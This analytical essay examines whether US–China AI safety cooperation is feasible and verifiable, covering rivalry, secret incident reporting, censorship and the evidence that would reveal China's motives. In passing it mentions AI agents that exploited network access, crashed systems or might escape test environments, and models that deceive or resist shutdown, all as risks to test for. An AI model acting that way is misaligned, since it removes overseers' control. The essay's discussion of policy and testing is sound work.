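Rivalry also limits how much the two governments will try to act together. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Xue Lan, in the interview translated by Tracking People's Daily, similarly calls the technologically leading countries "competitors" rather than "cooperators". Rivalry doesn't rule out a narrow agreement, since the governments that signed the 1963 treaty were also competitors.

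An agreement may depend more on the leaders' continued interest than on their original motives. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how U.S.–China climate cooperation relied on support from the top and shrank sharply when that support disappeared during Trump's first term. The article recommends joint research funded by private foundations because it can continue when official relations are bad, though officials would still have to act on the findings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

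### Where secrecy would get in the way

China's system of domestic control could make an agreement hard to verify even if the Party sincerely fears runaway AI. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. US federal law does not comprehensively require public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents.

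Chinese developers describe some failures in technical papers, including agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems. None of the papers Colville examined reported an agent that had broken through a properly secured test environment or harmed an outside party. This may never have happened, or the companies may have chosen not to report it. Foreign officials can't tell which, and an incident agreement would need to establish facts of this kind.

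The authorities can also cut off information that a company has been publishing. The developer Z.ai used to publish a list of software weaknesses found by its GLM-5.3 model, and said these weaknesses were already public. It later removed the list and said future findings would go through state databases. Outsiders lost a way to follow what the model could do, though there are good reasons to delay publishing a weakness until someone has fixed it.

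An inspector also could not count on help from independent people in China. Colville notes that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy, and Wang describes the silencing of journalists, lawyers and campaigners who might have exposed a false report. American employees, by contrast, have resigned in protest and published their reasons.

Political censorship would also make it harder for foreign teams to test Chinese models. To find out whether a model had learned to deceive, foreign testers might ask for its training examples and internal logs. In a Chinese laboratory, those could include lists of forbidden subjects and records of what users had asked about them. Officials might refuse access to protect the censorship system, and the other side might wrongly conclude that they were hiding a dangerous model. Sealed tests could reduce this problem, because the foreign team would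 supply the tasks and see only the results that concern evasion.

Wang accepts that the dangers make some cooperation with China necessary, and the Human Rights Foundation asks for caution rather than a refusal to talk. Both worry that foreign governments might endorse censorship in the process. Negotiators could lower that risk by naming the behaviour they want to prevent. For example, they could agree to test whether models resist shutdown, which doesn't involve political speech. If they agreed only to make AI "safe and controllable", China could count its keyword filters as compliance.

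### What would favour one reading over another

More speeches about human control would be weak evidence for any one of the three readings, because we would expect them under all three. So would more signatures on the WAICO agreement. Actions that require China to give something up, or that it would take for only one of these purposes, would be better evidence.

| Observation | Reading it would favour | Main reason for caution |
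|---|---|---|
| Regulators require tests for deception and resistance to shutdown before launch | Cooperative | A company might treat the tests as a formality |
| China promptly reports an embarrassing failure at one of its own laboratories to another government | Cooperative | The other government may already have known about it |
| Regulators punish a company for hiding a model's evasive behaviour, though its political answers were acceptable | Cooperative | They might keep the case secret |
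| The compulsory agent standard gives police access to users' logs but has no test for evasion | Domestic control | A separate standard might cover evasion |
| China asks other states to treat forbidden political content as an AI safety risk | Domestic control | Other governments may ask for the same thing |
| WAICO pays for Chinese models but not for laboratories that could fail them | Competitive | Poor members may want working systems first |
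| Export licences become easier or harder to obtain as trade relations change | Competitive | A newly discovered danger might coincide with a trade dispute |

Reporting a failure would be especially informative, because a government that cared only about its image or market share would have strong reason to stay silent, particularly if nobody abroad had noticed.

Blocking a profitable open-weight release would be limited evidence that officials fear losing control of AI, because they could be guarding trade secrets. Their treatment of the same model at home would be better evidence. If they stopped a company from exporting a model on the grounds that it had escaped test environments, but let Chinese hospitals and banks keep using it, fear of losing control would be a poor explanation. That explanation would be good if they also made the company withdraw the model in China.

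The compulsory agent standard may provide the earliest of these tests, since officials have already begun drafting it.
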